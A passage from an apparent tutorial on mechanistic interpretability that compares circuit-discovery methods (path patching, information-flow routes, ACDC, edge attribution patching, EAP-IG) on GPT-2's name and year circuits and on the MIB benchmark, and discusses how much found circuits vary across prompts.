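None of the six checks removes the circuit while leaving the rest of the model intact, so a circuit could pass them all without being necessary. The user has to add that test, for example with a short TransformerLens script that ablates the circuit and then random sets of components of the same size.

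## Two worked cases: choosing a name and choosing a later year

Researchers have traced both the name task and the year task through GPT-2 Small using patching and, separately, information-flow routes. Many of the same heads turn up with both methods. Most of the disagreements arise because the methods measure different things.

### The name circuit

Wang and colleagues started from the model's prediction of "Mary" after "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and worked backwards using path patching. Ordinary patching changes a head's output for every later component, while path patching changes it only for one chosen target, such as the final logits or another head's queries, and holds all the other heads at their original outputs. If the logit difference then falls, the head influences that target directly rather than through another head.

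The search started with heads that affect the logits, then moved to heads that affect those heads, and so on back through earlier layers. This gave 26 heads in seven classes. In a label such as 9.6, the first number is the layer and the second is the head, both counting from zero.

| Class | Heads | Where they act | What they do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2.2, 4.11 | "went", just after the first "John" | Copy "John" onto the next token |
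| Duplicate-token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | Second "John" | Attend to the first "John" and signal its position |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | Second "John" | Attend to "went", using the copy of "John" there, and signal the same repeat |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Final "to" | Read the signal at the second "John" and turn the name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Final "to" | Attend to "Mary" and raise its score |
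| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | Final "to" | Attend to "Mary" and lower its score |
| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Final "to" | Make up for the name movers when a researcher removes them |

The "S" in "S-inhibition" stands for the subject, the repeated name. In the toy model from the first section, the name movers correspond to the copying head and the S-inhibition heads to the steering head. The backup class is the least uniform, since only four of its eight heads behave much like name movers on an ordinary run. Ahmad and colleagues argue that the apparent backup effect was already there before the removal.

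Wang and colleagues checked several of these roles separately. To see whether the name movers copy names in general, they passed the residual stream at various names through each head's value-output matrix and then the unembedding matrix. The original name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

They also asked what the S-inhibition heads write. These heads could signal which name occurs twice, or where its first occurrence is. The researchers patched in outputs from prompts that changed one signal or both, and the results roughly fit

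logit difference ≈ 2.31 · position + 0.99 · name

Position is 1 if the heads point to the place of the first "John" and −1 if they point to the place of "Mary". Name is 1 for "John", 0 for an unrelated name and −1 for "Mary". Reversing only the position gives a predicted value of −2.31 + 0.99 = −1.32. The measured value was −0.99, so the model now preferred "John". The heads therefore mostly signal a position in the sentence. A user who projected the heads' output onto the vocabulary and looked for names would miss this signal.

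### The routes for the same prompts

Ferrando and Voita extracted routes for prompts of this kind at τ = 0.03 and counted how often each head appeared. The routes consisted largely of heads from the circuit above, but they also contained several heads that Wang and colleagues hadn't included and that were active on nearly every prompt. Ferrando and Voita found similar routes in OPT-125M, a Meta model with the same number of layers and heads.

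They then did the same for prompts with three different names and subtracted one set of frequencies from the other. Some invented figures show what this does:

| Head | Share of routes, repeated name | Share of routes, three names | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic | 99% | 99% | 0 |
| Previous-token | 97% | 96% | 1 point |
| S-inhibition | 70% | 15% | 55 points |

The generic heads drop out, as hoped. They presumably do what any English sentence of this form requires, whether or not a name occurs twice.

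The previous-token heads also disappear from the comparison, although they are part of the circuit. In "When Alice and Tom went to the store, Sam gave a drink to", such a head copies "Tom" onto "went", just as it copied "John" in the original prompt, because "went" comes before the third name and a decoder-only model can't look ahead. The difference arises later, when an induction head finds an earlier match for the second "John" but not for "Sam".

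Patching still detects the previous-token heads because it replaces their output. With output from the three-name prompt, "went" holds the wrong name, so the induction heads no longer find their match at "John". Subtracting frequencies misses the previous-token heads because it only compares whether a head was active, and they were active both times.

Ferrando and Voita present this as an advantage of routes over patching. It separates heads that are specific to the task from heads that aren't, and Wang and colleagues had already found that 2.2 and 4.11 attend to the previous token even in random text. But a head can be necessary for a task without being specific to it. A circuit containing only the heads left after the subtraction would lack 2.2 and 4.11, whose output its induction heads need.

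### Where the name circuit falls short

The circuit keeps 87% of the logit difference, but Wang and colleagues also used a harder test to check whether it contains everything the model uses. If it does, removing the same heads from the circuit and the full model should have the same effect on both. This held for random sets of heads and for whole classes of heads, but a search for the worst case found sets whose removal left the two logit differences 3.09 apart, compared with an original difference of 3.56. A smaller circuit without the backup and negative heads came even closer to the full model's average logit difference, so that average alone is not enough to determine which account is right.

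The circuit seems to simply drop the repeated name and output the other one. Sentences that repeat both names are a good test of this, such as one that adds "Mary was happy" just before John gives the drink. Wang and colleagues found that an extra "Mary" raised GPT-2's error rate from 0.7% to 23%, while an extra "John" lowered it to 0.4%. The model clearly uses repetition, but it still gets most of the sentences with an extra "Mary" right, even though this simple procedure gives no answer for them.

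Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, ran the circuit on such sentences and compared its logit difference with the model's:

| Prompt | Full model | Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| "John" twice, "Mary" once | 3.48 | 3.12 |
| Both names twice | 2.12 | 2.72 |
| "John" twice, "Mary" three times | 1.23 | 3.17 |

The circuit does better than the model it is meant to explain because of the ablation. In the full model, head 8.6 divides its attention between the second "Mary" and the second "John". The circuit lets information about repetition through only at the second "John", because that was the only repeat in the original prompts. Ablating everything else therefore leads the circuit to the right answer. When Nainani and colleagues searched for new circuits on these sentences, they found all the same heads with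 some added connections. The original account of how those heads work together doesn't hold for the new prompts.

The circuit also does poorly at reproducing the model's mistakes. GPT-2 picks the wrong name on a little under 1% of ordinary prompts. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, found that the circuit matched the model's answer on 99.5% of the prompts the model gets right, but on only 15% of those it gets wrong. Using activations from three-name prompts instead of averages raised the match on errors to 41% but lowered the match on correct answers to 91%.

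They then searched for heads to add back at particular positions. With 63 additions, the circuit reproduced 75% of the errors in a new test set, up from 14%, and lost only 0.4 percentage points on the correct answers. Random additions of the same kind reproduced at most 41% of the errors.

Some of the added heads carry information about the object. In 107 of the 137 newly reproduced errors, the circuit switched to the right name when these heads received "snack" instead of the original object, such as "bone". So the object John gives away can affect which name GPT-2 predicts, and the simple procedure doesn't account for that.

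Researchers tested GPT-2 Small on sentences from 15 templates in which one of two names occurs twice. When they left the feed-forward blocks intact and replaced the outputs of all but 26 attention heads with averages from three-name prompts, the model kept 87% of the logit difference. This evidence doesn't support the broader claim that GPT-2 Small finds the indirect object by crossing out the repeated name.

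### The year circuit

Hanna and colleagues also used path patching for the prompt "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17". Their circuit has seven attention heads in layers 5 to 9 and the feed-forward blocks of layers 8 to 11.

The heads attend from the end of the prompt to the "32" and write the start year at the end position. The feed-forward blocks need this information to promote later years. But when the heads' output is projected onto the vocabulary, it promotes "32", a wrong answer, above every other token, so their direct effect alone would suggest that they work against the task.

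Blocks 9 and 10 raise the scores of the years after the start year. Block 11 does so mainly for the first 50 of them, which fits the length of most wars. Block 8 affects the prediction mostly through later blocks. Patching its direct path to the logits lowered performance by 14%, while patching its paths through later blocks lowered it by 39%. For block 10, the corresponding drops were 56% and 16%.

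The comparison depends on several neurons. Each neuron always promotes the same set of years, and the start year only changes how strongly it does so. Together, the ten most important neurons in block 10 roughly promote the years after the start year, and including more neurons makes the cut-off sharper.

To test the circuit, Hanna and colleagues gave the rest of the model a start year ending in 01 and let only the circuit's paths carry the real start year. The full model puts 81.7 percentage points more probability on right years than on wrong ones, and in this test the difference was 72.7 points. When they swapped the inputs, so that only the circuit got the 01 year, the difference fell to −36.6 points.

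### Start years ending in 01 and 00

The mechanism still works on the 1701 prompt. A component that raises the scores of 33 to 99 on the 1732 prompt raises the scores of 02 to 99 on the 1701 prompt, including 31 answers (02 to 32) that are wrong for 1732. Patching detects the effect of changing the start year.

Ferrando and Voita compared routes for the two prompts and found that the heads important for the original were also important for the 01 prompt. They say this contradicts Hanna and colleagues but is to be expected, because a start year of 1701 still requires a larger number to follow. They are right to expect it, since the model has to process the start year to determine that nearly every ending is allowed, and the same heads therefore perform the same function.

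That also means there is no contradiction. As with the previous-token heads, the route comparison records that a head was active both times, but not that it carried "32" the first time and "01" the second. The published comparison also counts only attention heads. In this circuit, they supply the start year, and the feed-forward blocks compare the years.

When Ferrando and Voita used start years ending in 00 instead, the routes changed and the heads from the circuit became less important. One explanation is that every ending from 01 to 99 gives a year later than 1700, so the model has no earlier endings to rule out. Tokenization is another possible explanation. GPT-2 stores some years, including 1700, as single tokens, so the prompt normally has no separate "00" for the heads to attend to. Forcing a split into "17" and "00" would give the model an unfamiliar pair of tokens. Either form of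 the year could make the heads less active, whether or not the model still compares years.

A better contrast would keep a two-token year and remove the comparison. Hanna and colleagues describe possible prompts for this, such as "1732 is smaller than 17", where GPT-2 simply repeats the "32" and relies on a different set of heads and feed-forward blocks. If the circuit's heads were also less important on these prompts, tokenisation couldn't be the reason.

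### Is patching fragile?

Ferrando and Voita conclude from the 01 and 00 results that patching is fragile, because its findings depend on a template that a person chose. Their experiment shows that subtracting routes also depends on the template, but it doesn't test the claim about patching directly, since both comparisons use routes.

Patching results depend on which prompts the replacement outputs come from. When Wang and colleagues replaced the outputs of their duplicate-token and induction heads with outputs from prompts that had different names in the same positions, the logit difference hardly changed. When they used prompts that changed the names' positions, it fell by nearly as much as when they patched the S-inhibition heads. A researcher who had tried only the first kind of prompt would have concluded that the duplicate-token and induction heads don't matter. *Towards Best Practices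 of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) also found that patching results are sensitive to details of the method.

Heimersheim and Nanda would answer that patching traces the difference between two prompts, so different pairs of prompts test different things. Replacing names while keeping the pattern of repetition shows where the model represents the names. Changing the second "John" to "Alice" shows what depends on a name occurring twice. On this view, the two results for the duplicate-token heads are compatible, and it takes both to show that the heads signal a position rather than a name.

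This is the better account of these cases, but it means researchers should at least report which contrast they used and what it holds fixed. Changing the start year to 01, for example, identifies components that carry or use the start year, but it can miss components that help GPT-2 produce a year at all. It is therefore fair to call a paper "fragile" if it uses one contrast and calls the result "the circuit for" a task. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend narrow contrasts for exploring and a wide range of prompts for confirming a circuit.

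The year circuit also has limits that choosing between 01 and 00 would not reveal. Given "The war ended in the year 1732 and started in the year 17", GPT-2 uses the same circuit and predicts a later year when it should predict an earlier one.

On prompts of the form "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", seven attention heads and four feed-forward blocks in GPT-2 Small keep about 89% of the model's preference for later years when the rest of the model is given a prompt whose start year ends in 01. This evidence doesn't show that GPT-2 Small has a greater-than circuit that it uses whenever a text calls for a larger number.

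## How accurately the methods find the right components

On the name and year tasks, information-flow routes contained many of the heads that researchers had already found by patching. This overlap is encouraging, but a circuit can contain most of the right parts and still not work. In *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024) give an example from subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 Small. One search method underrated the connection from the token embeddings to the first feed-forward block. Partly for this reason, its circuits reproduced none of the behaviour until they had 1,000 connections.

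A better test is to run each method's circuits and measure how much of the model's behaviour remains. For a fair comparison, every method needs the same prompts, replacement values and circuit sizes. A 2025 benchmark provides these, and information-flow routes do badly on it compared with gradient-based methods.

### ACDC and attribution patching

*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) presents ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery), which automates the patching that researchers used to do by hand. ACDC starts with the full graph and works backwards from the output. At each component, it replaces the activation on one incoming connection at a time with the value from the contrastive prompt. If the model's output probabilities barely change, it removes the connection permanently. On the year task, ACDC kept 68 of the roughly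 32,000 connections between components in GPT-2 Small. Earlier researchers had found all 68 by hand.

The drawback is that ACDC has to run the model again for each connection it tries. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once:

estimated effect of connection u → v = (u's output on the contrastive prompt − u's output on the original) · gradient at v's input

The gradient is of the logit difference or another chosen metric. Computing the formula takes only one run on each prompt and one backward pass. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) call this edge attribution patching (EAP) in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*.

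EAP's estimates of patching effects are rough. In a small model that completes Python documentation, Syed and colleagues found that the estimates explained only 27% of the variation in the true effects and were typically about twice as large. EAP still recovered the known circuits better than ACDC on two of three tasks. According to *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, this is because ranking the connections correctly matters more than getting the size of each effect right.

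EAP can fail badly when the gradient is near zero. Suppose a component's activation is 4 on the original prompt and 0 on the contrastive one. Each unit of activation up to 2 adds 1 to the logit difference, and anything above 2 adds nothing. Patching in the contrastive activation would lower the logit difference by 2, but EAP estimates no effect because the gradient at 4 is zero.

EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG) averages the slope over several points between the two prompts. At activations of 0.8, 1.6, 2.4, 3.2 and 4, the slopes are 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0. Their average is 0.4, so the estimated fall is 4 × 0.4 = 1.6, much closer to the true value of 2.

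Hanna and colleagues blend the token embeddings of the two prompts and run the model on each blend. Five blends therefore take five forward and backward passes, however deep the model is. A slower version blends the activations separately at each layer.

On all six tasks tested in GPT-2 Small, EAP-IG scores had a correlation above 0.8 with the true patching effects, and EAP scores had a lower correlation than EAP-IG scores on every task. But on the name task, the faithfulness of both methods' circuits levelled off at about 0.6, while circuits chosen by exact patching quickly passed 0.8.

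### Five seconds against eight minutes

Ferrando and Voita calculated their hundredfold speed-up from 50 name-task prompts, for which extracting routes took 5 seconds and ACDC took 8 minutes. They took the ACDC time from Conmy and colleagues, so the hardware may have differed, but you would expect such a gap between a method that runs the model once and one that runs it thousands of times.

Attribution patching doesn't have this problem. A backward pass takes roughly twice as much computation as a forward pass, so EAP takes about as much as four forward passes per pair of prompts, and EAP-IG with five blends about as much as 16. Routes take less because they need only one forward pass plus the time to score the connections, but the difference hardly matters for a short prompt in GPT-2 Small. The more important advantage of routes is that the user doesn't have to write a contrastive prompt.

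### The benchmark and its two scores

*MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), compares methods on four tasks: the name task, addition and subtraction with numbers of up to two digits, multiple-choice questions about the colour of an object, and school science questions from the AI2 Reasoning Challenge (ARC). The colour questions state the answer in the prompt, so they test only whether the model can pick the right letter. The benchmark uses GPT-2 Small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, each only on the tasks it does reasonably well.

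Every prompt has a fixed contrastive partner prompt, which replaces the second "John" with a third name in the name task and uses different numbers in the arithmetic task. Each method ranks the model's connections or components. Mueller and colleagues then build circuits containing 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 50% and 100% of the connections, replace the activations outside each circuit with those from the partner prompt, and calculate faithfulness as described earlier.

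This gives a curve of faithfulness against circuit size, which they turn into two scores:

- The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve. Higher is better.
- The circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and a horizontal line at 1. Lower is better, and 0 means that the circuit matches the model at every size.

Here is an invented curve with fewer points:

| Share of connections kept | Faithfulness | Distance from 1 | Area added to CPR | Area added to CMD |
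|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 1 | | |
| 10% | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.03 | 0.07 |
| 20% | 1.0 | 0 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| 50% | 1.2 | 0.2 | 0.33 | 0.03 |
| 100% | 1.0 | 0 | 0.55 | 0.05 |
| Total | | | 0.99 | 0.17 |

Each area is the width of the step times the average of the two heights. From 20% to 50%, for example, CPR gains 0.3 × (1.0 + 1.2)/2 = 0.33. The CPR of 0.99 looks almost perfect only because the larger circuits favour the right answer more strongly than the model does, which makes up for the smaller ones falling short. In CMD, the excess and the shortfall both add to the error.

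A random ranking scores about 0.25 for CPR and 0.75 for CMD. The faithfulness of its circuits typically stays near 0 until they contain half the model, then rises to 1 as the remaining components are added.

Both scores depend very little on circuits small enough to read, because circuits with up to 1% of the connections cover only 1% of the horizontal axis. On the name task in GPT-2 Small, Hanna and colleagues' EAP-IG circuits levelled off at 0.6 with up to 1,000 of 32,491 connections, or 3%. A shortfall of 0.4 over 3% of the axis adds only 0.012 to CMD. A method can therefore have a nearly perfect CMD even if its small circuits fail to reproduce much of the behaviour.

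### How routes score

These are the CMD scores on the public test set, with EAP-IG in the version that blends token embeddings:

| Task | Model | Random | Routes | EAP-IG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a name | GPT-2 Small | 0.75 | 0.42 | 0.03 |
| Choosing a name | Qwen-2.5 0.5B | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.02 |
| Choosing a name | Gemma-2 2B | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.04 |
| Choosing a name | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.01 |
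| Arithmetic | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.75 | 0.22 | 0.00 |
| Colour questions | Qwen-2.5 0.5B | 0.73 | 0.60 | 0.08 |
| Colour questions | Gemma-2 2B | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.06 |
| Colour questions | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0.14 |
| Science, easy | Gemma-2 2B | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.04 |
| Science, easy | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.11 |
| Science, hard | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.22 |

The average scores are 0.72 for random rankings, 0.61 for routes and 0.07 for EAP-IG, where lower is better. Routes do best on arithmetic, where they are clearly better than chance. They do worse than random rankings on the name task in Gemma and Llama, and both results held up on the benchmark's private test set. They also do slightly worse on the hard science questions, but that result may not be reliable, because on the private set routes scored 0.53 and random rankings 0.75.

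For Llama on the name task, routes also have a CPR of only 0.09. Faithfulness always ends at 1, so a circuit that did nothing until it contained half the model would still get about 0.25. A score of 0.09 means the route circuit did worse than no circuit for at least one size.

Mueller and colleagues also trained a small model, with six layers of four heads each, to solve the name task using a circuit they had specified in advance. This let them check whether each method ranked the right connections highest. They measured this with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen connection from the true circuit ranks above a randomly chosen one from outside it. Routes scored 0.71 and random rankings scored 0.44, while guessing would average 0.5.

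EAP-IG also scored 0.71, so the route method did just as well here. This may be because a model trained only on this task does little general language processing, which leaves fewer generic components for the route method to pick out by mistake. However, exact patching scored only 0.28 on the same model, so this one result is weak evidence.

### Is the comparison fair?

The benchmark favours methods that contrast pairs of prompts. Its circuits can leave out generic components without penalty, because the partner prompt supplies the same activations, but those components take up space in a route. EAP-IG ranks connections using the same prompt pairs and logit difference that the benchmark uses for scoring.

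The results for plain EAP suggest how much the partner prompt matters. When Mueller and colleagues ran EAP with average activations instead of the partner prompt's, its CMD on the name task in GPT-2 rose from 0.03 to 0.29, not far below the 0.42 for routes. Across all eleven rows of the table, its average rose from 0.08 to 0.19. The contrast helps a lot on GPT-2, but it can't account for most of the gap between 0.07 and 0.61. Even without the partner prompt, EAP uses the logit difference and is therefore tied to a particular answer, whereas routes aren't.

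Mueller and colleagues also had to adapt the route method. Ferrando and Voita trace connections between positions in one prompt, while the benchmark requires a ranking of connections between components across a whole task. Because importance scores are local, Mueller's team built the circuit step by step from the output instead of ranking all the connections at once. The benchmark scores therefore apply to a method closely related to the LM Transparency Tool's, not to the tool itself.

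These are good reasons not to conclude that routes describe a prediction wrongly. But most people who trace a prediction want to know which components to change to get a different answer, and the benchmark measures something close to that. On the name task in Llama, picking connections at random would have worked slightly better than following the routes. If a good contrastive prompt exists, EAP-IG is the better way to find candidate components. Routes remain useful for a first look at a prediction that has no natural contrast.

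EAP-IG's excellent scores are for connections, but some users want a list of heads. When Mueller and colleagues applied integrated gradients to the entries of components' output vectors instead, the average CMD was 0.32. Part of the difference comes from the way components are counted, since keeping part of a component counts as keeping the same part of all its outgoing connections. Still, a ranking of components may be much less precise than EAP-IG's scores suggest.

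Exact patching isn't a perfect standard either. Its CMD on the name task was 0.02 for GPT-2 but 0.49 for Qwen. Mueller and colleagues ran it on fewer examples because it is slow, which may partly explain this. Exact patching also tests each connection separately, and removing many together can have quite a different effect.

### The 2025 shared task

The BlackboxNLP workshop used the benchmark for a competition in 2025. Three teams entered eight methods for finding circuits, and the best of them matched or beat the strongest earlier methods (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025, *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*).

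Mondorf, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, averaged the scores from EAP and both versions of EAP-IG with those from edge pruning, which learns through training which connections it can switch off. They started the edge pruning from the EAP-IG scores to save time. On the three combinations of model and task they tried, the average CPR rose from 1.59 for EAP-IG to 1.83, while CMD stayed at 0.03. Averaging only the three gradient methods didn't improve the average CPR, so the gain seems to have come from the edge pruning. They also tried routes but dropped them because the results were clearly weaker.

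Another team found that some connections score positive on one sample of prompts and negative on another. They removed these connections and reserved a fixed share of each circuit for connections that help the right answer. The resulting circuits had a CMD of 0.02 for GPT-2 and 0.01 for Qwen on the name task, but 0.45 for Llama on the colour questions, where EAP-IG had 0.14. IPE, the path-scoring method of Brunello and colleagues, was also uneven across models, with a CMD of 0.02 for GPT-2 and 0.57 for Qwen on the name task. Good results on GPT-2 Small are therefore not enough to recommend a method for other models.

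### Matryoshka attribution

In September 2026 a new method took first place on the benchmark's leaderboard. *Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) reports an average CPR of 5.6 for the method, compared with 1.95 for the runner-up.

The method learns a score for each component or connection through training. At each step, it picks a random circuit size k and turns the scores into weights between 0 and 1 that add up to k. Each component's output then becomes a mixture:

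mixed output = weight · its own output + (1 − weight) · its output on the contrastive prompt

With a weight of 0.8, an output of 3 and a contrastive output of 1, the mixture is 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 1 = 2.6. Training adjusts the scores so that the model still favors the right answer. Because k changes during training, a single run produces one ranking for every size, with each smaller circuit contained in the larger ones. Earlier methods of this kind needed a separate training run for each size. After a single step of simple training, the method's scores are on average a weighted version of the integrated-gradient scores.

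A circuit that matched the model at every size would have a CPR of 1, so a CPR of 5.6 means that these circuits favour the right answer far more strongly than the model does. They can do this by leaving out components that work against the answer, such as the negative name movers in GPT-2 Small. Such circuits are useful for finding components that support an answer, but they don't accurately show how the model reached it. CMD is a better measure of that. Arora and colleagues had earlier found that RelP, their gradient method for scoring neurons, ranked first on CMD in three of five Llama tasks and second in the other two.

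The Matryoshka paper itself criticises CPR for having no upper limit and giving so much weight to large circuits. It proposes a measure called compactness, based on how often the circuit ranks the right answer above the contrastive one. Compactness puts circuit sizes on a logarithmic scale, so the range from 0.1% to 1% counts as much as the range from 10% to 100%. This better suits someone looking for a short list of components, but the new method's lead mostly disappears on this measure. Depending on the units, it is either ahead of integrated gradients or slightly behind. Training it more often on small circuits puts it ahead but lowers its CPR somewhat.

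### What users can run today

The LM Transparency Tool offers only the information flow routes method. Among the tools with an interactive display, CircuitKIT has the best selection of algorithms. Seth and colleagues have tested six of them most widely, including EAP, EAP-IG and ACDC, and seven others less, including RelP and the layer-by-layer version of EAP-IG.

CircuitKIT doesn't include Matryoshka attribution or the winning combination from the shared task. The code for both is public, but using either means working with a research repository. For most users, EAP-IG remains the sensible choice, since its CMD is already close to zero on many of the benchmark's tasks.

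The Matryoshka paper also reports that the weaker gradient methods mostly agreed with the new method's ranking of attention heads but disagreed with its ranking of feed-forward blocks. A low score from plain EAP is therefore less reason to dismiss a feed-forward block than a head, and it is worth including a few low-scoring blocks in the ablation tests.

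## From one prompt to a claim about the model

A trace explains one prediction. To say that a model has a head for copying names, or a circuit for comparing years, a researcher needs traces of many prompts and a way to combine them without hiding the differences between prompts.

### Frequency and average importance

Two numbers summarise how each attention head behaves over many prompts:

activation frequency = predictions in which the head passes the threshold τ / all predictions

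average importance = sum of the head's importance over all predictions / all predictions

They can rank heads quite differently. Take two invented heads, each with a single connection, over 100 predictions:

| Head | Importance | Frequency at τ = 0.01 | Frequency at τ = 0.03 | Average importance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 2% every time | 100% | 0% | 2% |
| Occasional | 20% in ten predictions, otherwise 0 | 10% | 10% | 2% |

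The averages are equal, and the choice of τ determines which head looks more active. Reporting both numbers, with τ, avoids the problem.

A researcher can also subtract one dataset's numbers from another's, as with the name prompts, to find heads that are more active on one kind of text.

### What Llama 2 does with code, sums and other languages

In 2024, Ferrando and Voita applied these measures to Llama 2 7B, starting with 1,000 sentences of ordinary web text. At each token, they scored the terms that made up the residual stream in every layer. A high score means that a head contributed a lot at that token. It doesn't show that the contribution reached the predicted word, because they didn't trace a route back from the prediction.

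Two kinds of head stood out. One was the previous-token head, defined as a head for which, in at least 70% of cases, more than half of its influence came from the token just before. Influence was measured by contribution rather than attention weight. Nearly all the heads that met this test were by far the most important in their layers.

Subword-merging heads join the pieces of a split word. To qualify, a head had to take more than half of its influence from earlier pieces of the same word in at least 70% of cases. Its total influence on first pieces also had to be no more than 0.005% in at least 70% of cases. Llama 2 has several of these heads in its lower layers, where they are among the most important.

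The researchers then ran 1,000 sentences from each of several other domains: code, addition and subtraction, and text in English, Russian, Italian and Spanish. Some heads that hardly mattered on web text became highly important in one domain, and these heads differed between code, addition and non-English text. Singular value analysis of some non-English heads gave tokens that fitted their domain, as it did for the code heads described earlier.

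This is good evidence that the model uses different heads for different text, but weaker evidence that the heads are specialised for a task. In the same experiments, which components mattered depended more on the token the model was reading than on the one that came next. A "code head" might therefore respond to brackets and indentation rather than to anything about programming. The researchers also didn't ablate the heads. A direct test would be to remove them and check whether predictions get worse by more on code than on ordinary text.

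### Routes and patching together

*The Same But Different* combined routes with path patching to test whether multilingual models use the same parts for the same grammar in English and Chinese. Routes made it possible to compare the languages without matched prompts. Path patching could then show which heads affected the answer and help identify what they did.

The first experiment used the name task in BLOOM-560M, with routes for 50 sentences in each language. The heads' activation frequencies correlated at 0.72 between English and Chinese. The correlation between English name sentences and English past-tense sentences was 0.48. Two quite different tasks thus share many heads, so the 0.72 would mean little without this comparison. The researchers then used path patching and found that mostly the same heads performed the same functions in both languages, and that these functions matched those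 in GPT-2's name circuit.

The past tense was harder to study. English changes the verb in "Now I walk. Yesterday I also walked", but Chinese uses the same form in both places. Path patching isn't possible in Chinese because there is no wrong form to use as a contrast. In the routes for Qwen2-0.5B-Instruct, head 21.3 was often active in both languages, while head 19.4 was often active only in English.

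Path patching on the English pairs independently identified heads 19.4 and 19.5, which promote past-tense words in general. It missed the heads that supply the verb, because both prompts in a pair use the same verb. The researchers found three of those heads, including 21.3, by measuring how strongly each head's output promoted forms of the verb.

Ablation supported this division of labour. Removing the three copying heads lowered the verb by an average of 142 places in the English ranking and 202 in the Chinese one. Removing the two past-tense heads left the right English verb roughly where it was but raised its present-tense form by 83 places. Removing the last few feed-forward blocks reduced the share of English prompts with the right word ranked first from 58% to 18%. The Chinese share fell only from 25% to 24%, though it could not have fallen as far.

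### The same heads with different inputs

Sharing a head doesn't mean using it in the same way. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, trace what makes each head attend where it does, which information-flow routes can't show. Their method, ACC++, splits the score that a head at position i gives to position j:

score(i, j) = sum over k of (x(i) · u_k) · s_k · (v_k · x(j))

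The directions u_k and v_k and the strengths s_k come from a singular value decomposition of the head's query-key matrix. A candidate signal is whatever one earlier component writes along one of these directions. ACC++ ranks the signals by their estimated effect on the attention weight, then removes them in that order until the weight falls below a threshold. For the name task, the threshold is 2.5 divided by the number of tokens the head can attend to.

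Suppose a head can attend to ten tokens, so the threshold is 0.25, and it puts a weight of 0.6 on "Mary". Removing the strongest signal lowers the weight to 0.4, and removing the second as well lowers it to 0.2, which is below the threshold. ACC++ adds both signals to the circuit, then repeats the process for any heads that wrote them. It needs only one run of the model and no contrastive prompt, but it doesn't trace what led a feed-forward block to write its signal.

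The researchers built 3,000 name prompts by combining 15 wordings with both orders of the names, 100 times each. They traced every prompt that the model got right and grouped the circuits by how many signals they shared. The groups depended on the model:

- GPT-2 Small's circuits split cleanly by the order of the names, with no clear grouping by wording.
- Pythia-160M's circuits grouped mainly by wording.
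- Gemma-2 2B's circuits followed neither pattern clearly.

In GPT-2 Small, the name mover head 9.9 appears in both groups but receives very different signals. In "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", the right name, "Kelly", comes second. Four heads mark it as the second item in a pair, and 9.9 attends to that mark. When the right name comes first, this can't work, and 9.9 relies on more general cues about parallel structure. A language model wrote these descriptions of the signals, so they are less certain than the split.

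Whether these are two circuits or one depends on how a circuit is defined. The groups were less distinct when the researchers compared only which components appeared, because many components appear in both. Similarly, mGPT, a multilingual model, used mostly the same heads and feed-forward blocks for name prompts in English, Spanish, French and Portuguese, but some of the signals were specific to a language. The English–Chinese correlation of 0.72 therefore shows that the two languages use many of the same heads, but not that those heads receive the same information.

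In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) found an even sharper split on subject-verb agreement. They extracted a circuit from GPT-2 Small for each of 1,000 prompts and compared the circuits' connections. The prompt templates fell into two groups, with circuits that overlapped a lot within each group but hardly at all between groups. They argue that a complete circuit for a task may be unattainable because nobody can test every possible wording.

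The results for Pythia support this argument, but those for GPT-2 Small suggest it may be too pessimistic. In GPT-2 Small, the 30 combinations of 15 wordings and two name orders produced only two main groups of circuits, so a model may have far fewer circuits for a task than there are ways to phrase it. Grouping the circuits before averaging them is still a good idea, because an average over two groups may describe a circuit that no prompt uses.

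### How much depends on the sample

*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) reports that edge attribution patching found different circuits for the name task even when only the names changed. ACDC's circuits varied substantially with the order in which it visited the heads in each layer, although that order has nothing to do with the task.

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, explain part of the variation. Even when they measured patching effects exactly, a connection's effect varied widely between name prompts, so its average over a sample is an estimate with some error. Small errors can change which connections make the cut-off. If a circuit keeps the 200 highest-scoring connections, and those ranked 200th and 201st score 0.101 and 0.100, a slightly different sample can easily swap them.

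They recommend bootstrap resampling, which is drawing a new sample of the same size from the original prompts, with repeats allowed, and running the whole search again. They did this 100 times and summarised the results with the average overlap between circuits, calculated like CircuitKIT's stability score, and the share of prompts on which the circuit and the full model give different answers. For a shortlist of heads, counting how often each one reappears is also useful. A head that makes the top ten in 98 of 100 resamples is a much more reliable finding than one that makes it in 55.

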